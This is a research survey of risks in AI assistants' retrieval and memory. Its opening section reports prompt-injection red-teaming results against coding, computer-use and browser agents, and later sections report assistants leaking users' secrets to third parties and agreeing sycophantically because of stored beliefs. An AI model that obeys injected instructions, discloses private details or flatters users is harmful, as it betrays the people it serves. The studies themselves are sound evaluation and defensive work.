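Anthropic also warns that testing a model only against a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, because the model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one. For coding and computer use, it therefore uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that improves through practice and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test tries each ready-made attack ten times. The table shows Fable 5.1's results with and without safeguards. As safeguards in coding and computer use, probes check tool results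 for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second program also blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
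| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but the success rate was six times as high with the stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. An injection rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic considers the stronger test much harsher than reality, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually do not know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. The safeguards made attacks succeed less often, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

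Older results also show that attack success rates depend on the attacker and the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. For Fable 5.1, computer use is instead the safest setting in the table and coding the most exposed. The drop in attack success for computer use is large enough to suggest real progress. The higher coding figures do not show that models got worse, because the attacks were different.

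Every successful coding attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is less resistant to injection than Fable 5.1. To guard against misuse by users, Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when the hacking classifier is triggered, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the test with the earlier attacker and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. No attack succeeded in the 369 and 2,826 requests, respectively, that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

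Fable 5.1 might have resisted the remaining attacks less well, because the classifier did not select requests at random and the attacks that triggered it may have been the more effective ones. Gray Swan had also trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models, which may have made its attacks better suited to Opus 4.8. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, switching to the older model made no difference.

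A more capable model can be less safe. Fable 5.1 outperforms Claude Sonnet 5 on most tasks, but Sonnet 5 had much lower attack success rates, at 19.47% for the stronger coding attacks without safeguards and 0.28% for the browser attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable in November, so the table describes the previous version.

### Secrets that the search brings up

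Retrieval can also reveal private information to the wrong person when nobody has planted malicious text. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells a colleague in a private chat about plans to resign. The user later asks an assistant to draft an email to a manager about "future goals". The search finds the chat because resigning is closely related to future goals, and the assistant writes in the draft that the user has accepted another job.

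To measure such leaks, the researchers generated four fictional communities with 48 users and nearly 32,000 documents, including emails, chats, blog posts and purchase records. They recorded who was allowed to know each secret. An assistant with access to one user's documents answered messages in that user's place. A second model played an acquaintance and tried for up to ten rounds to learn a secret by asking about it or steering the conversation towards it.

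On average, five models from 2025 revealed a user's secret to someone who should not have known it in 15.80% of conversations. Under direct questioning, the rate ranged from 6.13% for GPT-5-Nano to 26.56% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. An explicit instruction to protect the user's secrets lowered the average to 5.12%, but Kimi-K2's rate under direct questioning rose from 14.58% to 18.13%.

The instruction changed what the models disclosed but had almost no effect on what the search returned. With or without it, the search returned a document containing the secret in about 62% of turns with a person who was not entitled to know the secret, so only the model could then keep it from that person.

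In 35.75% of the relevant conversations, assistants also kept secrets from people who were allowed to know them. The instruction reduced this to 27.80%, so on average the models became better at judging who could know what, rather than just more guarded. When the questioning was indirect, however, GPT-5-Nano's rate of unnecessary secrecy rose from 23.92% to 38.36%.

Indirect questions led to leaks in 15.28% of conversations, almost as often as direct ones (16.31%). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that innocent conversation could expose secrets by accident. Their test does not quite show this, because the questioner was still steering towards a known secret, which an ordinary acquaintance would not do. However, the figures may be too low, because the researchers counted only complete disclosures, not hints.

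### Filtering before the model reads

Privacy Conductor, a design that Thornton and colleagues published in October 2026, places a gate between the assistant and the document store so that the model never receives, and so cannot reveal, documents the person asking may not see. When a query arrives, the software first finds the identifiers of documents that might be relevant. The gate then checks each document's label against the person's identity. After this check, the software fetches the permitted documents and adds them to the context window. The check comes before the fetch because a ranking based on the full text could itself reveal something about the restricted documents.

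The researchers tested the gate with the records of a fictional clinic. Each document's label lists the roles that may read it, how sensitive it is and whom it concerns. To read a patient's record, a person must have a permitted role and be assigned to that patient. A nurse can therefore read only the charts of assigned patients, and a doctor doing administrative work does not get a doctor's access. The gate's decision does not depend on the wording of the request, so rephrasing it cannot widen access.

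Of the 2,520 possible pairings of 24 people with 105 documents, the gate permitted 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as its policy specified. This confirms that the software works as designed, but errors in the policy or the labels could still let a document reach the wrong reader.

Writing those labels is expensive for an organisation with millions of documents. Thornton and colleagues tested whether language models could do it, using six models in seven configurations. The models assigned the right level of sensitivity to 78% to 86% of the documents but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With their labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 of the combinations that it should have denied, and blocked between 26 and 100 of the 259 that it should have permitted. GPT-5.4's labels led to the fewest improper releases, but they also caused the gate to block nearly two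 in five legitimate requests.

The models' labels were also inconsistent. When the researchers had each configuration label the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed between runs. Taking a majority vote over the five runs improved one model's results only a little and made another's slightly worse. The likely reason is that a record's text can show that it concerns mental health, but not which staff the clinic has chosen to let read it. A single annotator wrote the labels treated as correct, and another expert might have chosen differently. This weakens the comparison with those labels but does not affect the finding that decisions changed between runs.

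In a separate test without the gate, the researchers gave the models 214 cases based on court rulings under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model answered 87.8% of them correctly. But only 20 cases involved a prohibited disclosure, and the model allowed 11 of those.

Human labelling avoids these errors but has other drawbacks. The clinic has to keep the list of staff assignments current, since an outdated entry would produce a wrong decision. Each label also covers a whole document, so if a record contains both a diagnosis and a billing code, a billing clerk gets either both or neither.

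The gate works best when the person asking is also the person who will read the answer, as in PrivacyBench's conversations, where a gate with the right labels could have kept the secret from the model. But the gate would have released the private chat for the email to the manager, because the user who asked for the email was entitled to read the chat. For the same reason, it would release the tenant's own diagnosis for the letter to the landlord.

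An assistant that acts on an injected instruction does so with the user's permissions. An access gate can keep the attacker from documents that the user may not read, but not from the user's own inbox. Thornton and colleagues assumed that everyone involved acts in good faith and did not test the design against attacks.

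## Wrong, outdated and overused memories

Memory can also mislead an assistant when nobody attacks it and the user is the only reader. Suppose that in November the tenant asks about train fares and mentions, "I might move to Leeds in spring". The memory system may drop the "might" and store "User is moving to Leeds in spring". During consolidation, it may combine this entry with another about a sister in Leeds and record that the tenant is moving in with her. If the tenant decides in February to stay and never tells the assistant, the entry remains. In March, when the tenant asks for birthday present ideas for a colleague, the assistant may suggest a guidebook to Leeds.

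The likely errors depend on how the system keeps its memories. If every prompt includes a profile of the user, the Leeds entry is there even when it is irrelevant to the question. A system that searches its store for relevant facts can leave the entry out, but it may miss one of those facts or find an old version. In a long conversation, a summary eventually replaces the original messages, and the model can no longer access anything the summary omits.

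### How a possibility becomes a fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. In all ten trials, both products rewrote a tentative remark about a colleague's promotion as a plain statement that she was an administrator. A control system that stored messages word for word never did so.

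The wording then affected what models did with the entry. Kwon gave five models a false entry about the colleague, Alice, and asked them to decide whether to grant her requests for access to a computer system. When the entry stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "probably" cut that share to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. For four of the five models, attributing the flat claim to an unnamed user made almost no difference.

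Kwon also staged conversations in which Alice had once been an administrator but no longer was. If the conversation mentioned the change, both products corrected the entry and the model made no wrong decisions. If the change never came up in the conversation, as with the tenant's decision to stay, both products kept the old role without marking it as outdated, and the model wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These tests used only 16 requests per product, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

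### False and missing entries

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six memory systems at saving facts, updating them and answering questions from them, to find where errors enter. The researchers wrote about 30,000 exchanges between an assistant and 20 invented users, and listed what a system should save or change after each session. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answers and did the scoring. The table gives the results as percentages. Zep has no figures for saving because it does not let outsiders retrieve the facts saved from a given session.

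| System | Facts saved | Accuracy of saved facts | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
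| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

Most failed updates were omissions, and the systems rarely changed an entry wrongly. Chen and colleagues warn that this does not show the systems are reliable, because a system cannot update a fact it never saved. MemOS did best on most measures, but several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops it, so an independent test would be useful.

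MemOS also saved far more than the other systems, including more false details. The researchers had put false details into the assistant's replies, and the user neither confirmed nor denied them. In one conversation, the assistant's reply mentions that Linda and Mark supported the user, the user responds about Linda and Joseph, and the memory system stores Mark. MemOS ignored only 45% of such details. Memobase ignored 81%, but it saved little information of any kind. When the researchers padded each user's history with irrelevant conversation to about a million tokens, the share of facts that Mem0 saved fell from 43% to 3%. MemOS saved more than before, but ignored only 29% of the false details.

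Newer systems have improved most at saving facts. On the same test, *MemReader* (2026) reports that a small model saved 96.6% of the facts and missed only 5.1% of the updates, yet MemOS still answered more questions correctly. Good memory entries therefore do not guarantee correct answers. The system in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), by contrast, still missed 48.6% of updates, even though it learns from a program that checks its edits. On the longer histories, *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its system answered 70.8% of questions correctly but was worse than the best earlier systems at ignoring false details.

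### Entries that have gone out of date

A search for similar text does not favor the newer of two entries. If the store holds "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", both match a question about the cyclist's current team roughly equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed over time. Similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time.

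Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But for 97% of the questions, the top five results still contained both old and current versions, and the model reads all five. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same first result for every question, only one of which kept the outdated versions. When the entries showed no dates, keeping the old versions lowered answer accuracy by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another.

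Overwriting the old entry solves this problem if the system can match entries that describe the same fact. A system that matched full names put the current version first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% of the time when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". For a system that compared entries by overall similarity, as many memory products do, the rate fell from 85.9% to 51.3%.

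Often the user never states the change. If the tenant asks in April how to set up broadband in a new flat in York, they have probably dropped the plan to move to Leeds. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such cases for *STALE* and hid them in long chat histories. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%.

The form of the question mattered a great deal. In the simpler cases, where both remarks concerned the same thing, Gemini answered correctly 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held. When the question took the old fact for granted, Gemini objected only 30% of the time. For example, the question might describe a user who had cycled to work as riding every day, even though the user had since broken a leg.

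Adding a memory product did not generally help. Four of the five that Chao and colleagues tested scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, below the 8.7% that the same underlying model scored by reading the chat history directly. The fifth, LightMem, scored 17.8%. Its search usually found the new information, but when a question assumed the old fact, 99% of the answers were wrong even when the search had found the new information. When saving new information, LightMem found the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating.

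### Summaries that replace a conversation

Most popular agents, like Codex, replace a long conversation with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the trigger as

ℓ(Hᵗ) ≥ α · L_max

where ℓ(Hᵗ) is the length of the history so far in tokens, L_max is the most the model can read, and α is the fraction of that limit at which compaction starts.

Suppose the tenant begins a long planning session with "don't contact my landlord until I've decided". A summary that reads "User is moving to Leeds. Next step: give notice" omits both the tenant's indecision and the instruction. This loss happens in the middle of the task, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent cannot detect it from the summary. The risk grows with repeated compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex shows users a warning that long threads and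 multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

Summaries can add errors as well as lose details. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 prompts that agent systems use to summarize their history (compaction) and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no source in the agent's tool results, and the model generated new reasoning of this kind at each compaction. Most failed runs followed a specific entry in a summary. The paper's remedy is to check each entry against the full history while it is still available and delete any that are unsupported.

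*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no compaction strategy consistently beat the default summary, even when the agent could consult the earlier conversation in a file. The paper notes that much of the context in real sessions consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else. A benchmark that states its task once, in full, may therefore understate what users lose through compaction.

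### Memories applied where they do not belong

Even a true and current memory can make an answer worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two such faults. In the first, the model brings a memory from one part of the user's life into its answer to an unrelated question. In the second, called *sycophancy*, a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user when the question calls for an objective answer. For example, a user who believes that taxidermy is honourable might ask how to decorate a lodge and be told why it needs mounted animals.

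The benchmark has 200 cases for each fault and 100 in which the model should use its memories. Each case pairs a question with 4 to 16 facts (ten on average) about an invented user, which the researchers placed in the system prompt. A program created the cases by varying the memories and questions and favouring combinations that produced the behaviour under test in three models. For the two faults, the researchers then kept combinations that also produced the fault in three other models. Human annotators removed implausible cases.

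Another model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The researchers ran each of the 400 fault cases three times. The table shows the percentage of cases that failed on a single try and the percentage that failed at least once in three tries. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the model did not make full use of helpful memories on a single try.

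| Model | Intrusion, one try | Intrusion, three tries | Sycophancy, one try | Sycophancy, three tries | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 88.0 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 17.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 18.0 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 18.0 | 33.5 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 30 |
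| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 19.5 | 38.0 | 87.0 | 98.5 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 25.0 | 47.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 21 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 24.0 | 49.5 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.0 | 56.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.0 | 59.0 | 84.5 | 96.0 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 96.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5 | 59.5 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 4 |
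| Kimi-K2-0905 | 37.5 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.0 | 76.0 | 93.0 | 99.5 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 79.5 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 76.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 12 |

Over three tries, the median model failed 53% of the intrusion cases and about 98% of the sycophancy cases. On one try, the medians were 28% and 87%. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the sycophancy cases close to ordinary use, but the program favoured cases of both kinds that made models fail. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often typical conversations go wrong.

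The comparison shows that a model can use memory well without overusing it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rarely used a memory where it didn't belong, but they failed to use helpful memories in more than half the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 used memories inappropriately at a similar rate and failed to use helpful ones in only 2% of cases. Larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently better.

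To check how much of the sycophancy came from memory, the researchers removed the memories and put the same questions to five models. About 30% of the cases still failed. Some of these may not be real failures, because the judging model was still shown the memories and could mistake a coincidence for agreement. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, and sycophancy fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model. So most of the sycophancy depends on the particular beliefs in memory.

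In the cases checked, the judging model and a human annotator agreed on whether an answer had failed 79% of the time for intrusion and 78% of the time for sycophancy. The judging model was too strict about intrusion. The annotator confirmed only 68% of the intrusion failures it reported, so the true rates may be lower. The automatic ranking of the models is more dependable, since human preferences among eight of them closely matched it.

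### Memory and agreement with the user

According to *Memadapter* (2026), another test, MemSyco-Bench, is based on the idea that a memory can be relevant to a question without being evidence for the answer. If the tenant is sure that landlords may never charge late fees, that belief is relevant to a question about the lease but does not change what the lease allows. Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the question is unsettled.

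Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) included this condition in their measurements in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement from particular invented users, and labelled how well founded each claim was. They compared the answers of 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

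A profile of someone else had little effect, so the increase did not come merely from having a profile in the prompt. The user's own profile had a weaker effect, adding only 3.9 points, when a long conversation about science, mathematics and programming separated it from the message. That conversation on its own slightly reduced agreement, while conversations with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they were another user's.

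Invented profiles may be tidier than real ones. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that did not hint that the writer was at fault. Memory profiles drawn from the students' conversations raised the share of such answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

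The other two models showed no significant change with a profile. With the full conversations, GPT-5.1 still showed no significant change, but Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points. Llama's rate also rose by 15 points with artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user, so a long context alone can affect some models. With 38 users and ten conflicts, the study could have missed small effects. Its prompt also told the models to personalise their answers, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' contents.

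In both studies, stored context usually made models agree with the user more, but the size of the increase varied too much between models and questions for a single figure to describe it. A model can also agree that it remembers something the user never said. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this by including questions about things the user never told the assistant.

### What helps, and what it costs

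The simplest fix is to preserve the uncertainty in the original remark. In a second study, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) compared two ways of recording 60 uncertain claims, one with the uncertainty in brackets after the claim and the other with labelled fields for source, certainty and date. A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the uncertainty survived in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed notes longer did not help. Adding labels is thus a small change, but much of the uncertainty was still lost under such heavy compression.

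Warnings added later work less well. In Kwon's access tests, some models ignored the label "unverified". Telling models to distrust the memory stopped nearly all the wrong decisions, but only because they referred every request to a human, including those where the memory was correct. When they could check the memory against a reliable staff directory, the three models tested made every decision correctly. In the tenant's case, the assistant could similarly ask "Are you still planning to move?" before acting on the entry, which takes the user a moment.

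Another approach is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried admitting only memories that were similar enough to the question. Averaged across several models, the strictest setting reduced intrusion from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, intrusion fell only to 31% and failure to use helpful memories rose only to 27%, while sycophancy barely changed. Instructions on when to use memories offered a better balance, though mainly for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

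Revising the store as soon as new information arrives gives the best results for outdated entries. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this, deciding which old entries to keep, replace or mark as stale, including those the new information affects only indirectly. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did much worse on ordinary requests that depended on the change without mentioning it, handling 32% of the simpler cases and 43% of the harder ones. *PACMI* (2026) records dependencies between memories, so that a change to one can invalidate those that rest on it. For example, if the move to Leeds falls through, a plan to sell the car before moving should be dropped too.

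Overwriting can destroy a good entry if the system wrongly matches it with another. In Murshed's tests, when the system overwrote entries by similarity, the search returned an entry about the wrong fact 6.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the system kept everything. Marking an old entry as invalid instead of deleting it makes such mistakes reversible, but the store keeps growing.

Systems can also let memories fade. Du describes one, MemoryBank, that strengthens important and frequently used memories and gradually drops neglected ones. This would remove a passing remark about Leeds that never came up again, but it could also remove the record of an allergy that the user mentioned only once. And if the assistant kept bringing up Leeds, the false entry would grow stronger.

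Users can correct some errors that no program could detect. For example, only the user knows that they have decided to stay. But users have to review the list to find these errors, and reviewing it doesn't stop the assistant from using a true entry where it isn't relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asks users to judge replies that use their memories in different ways, and trains a model on those preferences. This could teach an assistant to leave Leeds out of its answer to a question about a colleague's birthday, but users who enjoy being agreed with may also reward sycophancy.

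## Remembered facts disclosed in the wrong setting

An accurate and current memory can still do harm when the assistant writes to someone other than the user. For example, a tenant mentions a diagnosis of depression in April while asking about a medicine's side effects. In May, when the assistant writes the tenant's letter to the landlord about late rent, the diagnosis is in the context window, and the model includes it because it seems to explain the delay. A stray memory in an answer to the tenant would be an annoyance, but this letter discloses the diagnosis to the landlord.

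An access rule would not have prevented this disclosure, because the tenant is entitled to everything stored in their own memory. Keeping the diagnosis out required judging whether this particular recipient should see it.

The tenant may not know that the diagnosis is in memory. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in memory.

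In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. They opened accounts for two invented people and revealed about 83 personal details for each in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. ChatGPT kept 80.7% of the details and Claude 31.3%. On average, the memory users can inspect showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted all chats and memories and waited 48 hours, every assistant still disclosed some details.

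Jarin and colleagues also let Gemini send email, and in 31.9% of these tests a stored detail reached an outside recipient. They assumed that an adversarial or careless prompt would trigger the disclosure. The result therefore shows that a commercial product can send remembered facts to a third party, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Measuring violations and omissions

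The most detailed test of this failure is CIMemories, which Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta published in November 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It uses profiles of ten invented users. For each user, the researchers picked three life events, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity, and nine domains, such as finance, health and law. A language model then wrote up to seven facts for each event in each domain. The profiles average 147 facts each.

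The researchers wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as requesting a loan from a bank's loan officer. GPT-5 then labelled every attribute for every task as necessary or inappropriate to share. It did this ten times in each of three roles based on Alan Westin's surveys of privacy attitudes. The "fundamentalist" distrusts organisations that ask for personal data, the "pragmatic" weighs benefits against intrusion, and the "unconcerned" shares readily. The researchers kept a label only when all three roles agreed, and dropped tasks that had nothing to share or nothing to withhold.

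That left about 46 tasks per user. An average task had 6.7 attributes to share, 83.7 to withhold and about 56 that did not count either way. The test therefore covers only cases that are clear according to GPT-5's labels, and people might not agree with those labels.

Each tested model received all of a user's attributes, in a format copied from ChatGPT's memory, and wrote a message for each task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, listed the attributes that each message revealed. It counted only attributes whose full value appeared in the message, not hints or partial disclosures.

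The benchmark has two measures. For a task t, let yₜᵢ be the i-th of n messages, and let R(yₜᵢ, a) be 1 if that message reveals attribute a and 0 otherwise. P(a) is the set of tasks in which the model should withhold a, and S(t) is the set of attributes that task t needs.

Violation@n = average over a of [ max of R(yₜᵢ, a) over all t in P(a) and i ≤ n ]

Completeness = average over t of [ average of R(yₜᵢ, a) over all a in S(t) and i ≤ n ]

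Violation is averaged over attributes that at least one task should withhold, and measures whether an attribute *ever* appears where it should not. Completeness is averaged over tasks that need at least one attribute, and measures how much of the necessary information a typical message contains.

A small example uses three of the tenant's attributes and two tasks. A letter proposing a payment plan to the landlord needs the late payment and the salary but not the diagnosis. A message asking a doctor to review treatment needs only the diagnosis. The model writes two drafts for each task.

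| Message | Late payment | Salary | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, draft 1 | Shared, needed | Shared, needed | Withheld |
| Landlord, draft 2 | Shared, needed | Omitted, needed | **Leaked** |
| Doctor, draft 1 | Withheld | Withheld | Shared, needed |
| Doctor, draft 2 | **Leaked** | Withheld | Shared, needed |

With only the first drafts, no attribute leaks, so Violation@1 is 0%. With both drafts, the diagnosis and the late payment each leak once, so Violation@2 is 2/3, or 67%. The landlord's letters include the late payment both times and the salary once, so their completeness is 75%. The doctor's messages score 100%, which brings overall completeness to 87.5%.

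The model had six chances to leak something, three attributes in two drafts each, and leaked twice, a rate of 33% per chance. The violation score is 67%, twice that rate, because it measures the share of the user's private information that has leaked by the end, not the share of messages that contain a leak.

### Right subject, wrong details

The table gives the results for all ten users with five messages per task.

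| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also omitted the most information that recipients needed. Leaking less does not always mean omitting more, however. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B conveyed nearly the same share of the needed information, but Qwen leaked almost three times as many attributes. Mistral 7B did poorly on both measures.

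When GPT-5 wrote one message per task, its violation rate rose from 0.1% after the first task to 9.6% after 40. For a user with 147 attributes, that is about 14 leaked facts over 40 messages. At the table's rate for five messages per task, it would be about 37 facts over 200 messages. The count is cumulative and can only rise with use, so the growth does not mean that GPT-5 became less careful. A test with only one or two messages per user would have found almost no leaks.

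Some of the leaks were serious. In messages from GPT-5 and Qwen, a landlord negotiating a lease learned that the tenant had lost a nursing licence, and a benefits coordinator at work received a divorce case number. Emergency room staff asking about symptoms learned of a withheld bonus.

Many other leaks were more closely related to the subject of the message. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial information but also leaked 14.3% of the financial attributes it should have withheld. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure, because the model picks the right domain but fails to identify which details within it the recipient needs. They suggest that training for helpfulness may encourage this, since a message that includes everything also includes whatever was necessary. The tenant's assistant could make the same mistake by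 telling the landlord the balance of every bank account. A filter that blocked health information from letters about rent would catch the diagnosis but not the bank balances.

The researchers tried three prompts on GPT-5. One stressed completing the task, one asked for necessary information only, and the strictest asked for the "absolute minimum" and put privacy above everything else. Whenever a prompt reduced leaks, the model also left out more of the necessary information. The researchers conclude that models respond to such prompts by sharing everything or nothing.

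The granularity failure suggests that this happens because an instruction to be careful calls for sharing less without specifying which financial details a financial aid office needs. If the model cannot rank the details by need, it can obey only by withholding all of them, including the useful ones.

Larger Qwen models did better on both measures, but the gains eventually levelled off. Reasoning before answering reduced leaks in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with almost no effect on completeness. For five users, the researchers kept the necessary attributes in memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its completeness stayed the same, so an assistant may leak more the longer someone uses it.

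### Results from 2026

Later researchers have found CIMemories hard to reproduce. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used another benchmark for its main experiments, partly because the public version of CIMemories lacks many of its labels. The memories in CIMemories also depend on one another. In one profile, a memory mentions a girlfriend, but only earlier entries make clear whose girlfriend she is.

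*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to create new labels, which cost more than $500, and tested newer models against them.

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.9% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9.1% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 33.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.7% | 47.4% |
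| Qwen3-4B | 51.0% | 44.4% |

These percentages do not show how far models have improved since 2025, because both the labels and the judging model changed. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage because it was graded against its own standard. The table is more useful for comparing models with each other. The leading commercial models leaked far less than the small open ones on the same labels, and self-grading cannot explain the low rates of the two Gemini models. But completeness remained modest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which conveyed the most necessary information, also leaked the most of the four commercial models.

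Tamber and colleagues used their own test of 200 scenarios, which combine a few memories with results from tools, and based the scoring on people's judgements. They had selected scenarios in which models leaked, which raised the leak rates. A privacy prompt worked better here than in 2025. Adding a rule to consider the relationship between sender and recipient cut the share of GPT-5.5's messages that leaked from 23.3% to 14.5%, with no increase in omissions. With the rule, all six commercial models leaked less and produced more messages with neither a leak nor an omission. Claude Opus 4.7's omissions still rose, from 10.8% to 16.5%.

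Assistants still disclose details that don't belong in the setting, however. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 wrote to a foundation to request a $12,500 grant for a charity. It gave the correct budget but also included the balance of the charity's current account, which a banking tool had returned along with the budget figures.

Training can also reduce inappropriate disclosures. Tamber and colleagues trained small models with a reward based on people's explanations of what was sensitive. Nemotron's violation rate on CIMemories fell from 33.4% to 25.4%, while its completeness rose by three points. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a larger effect from self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. After 48 tasks, Violation@5 stayed below 5%, compared with about 26% for the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

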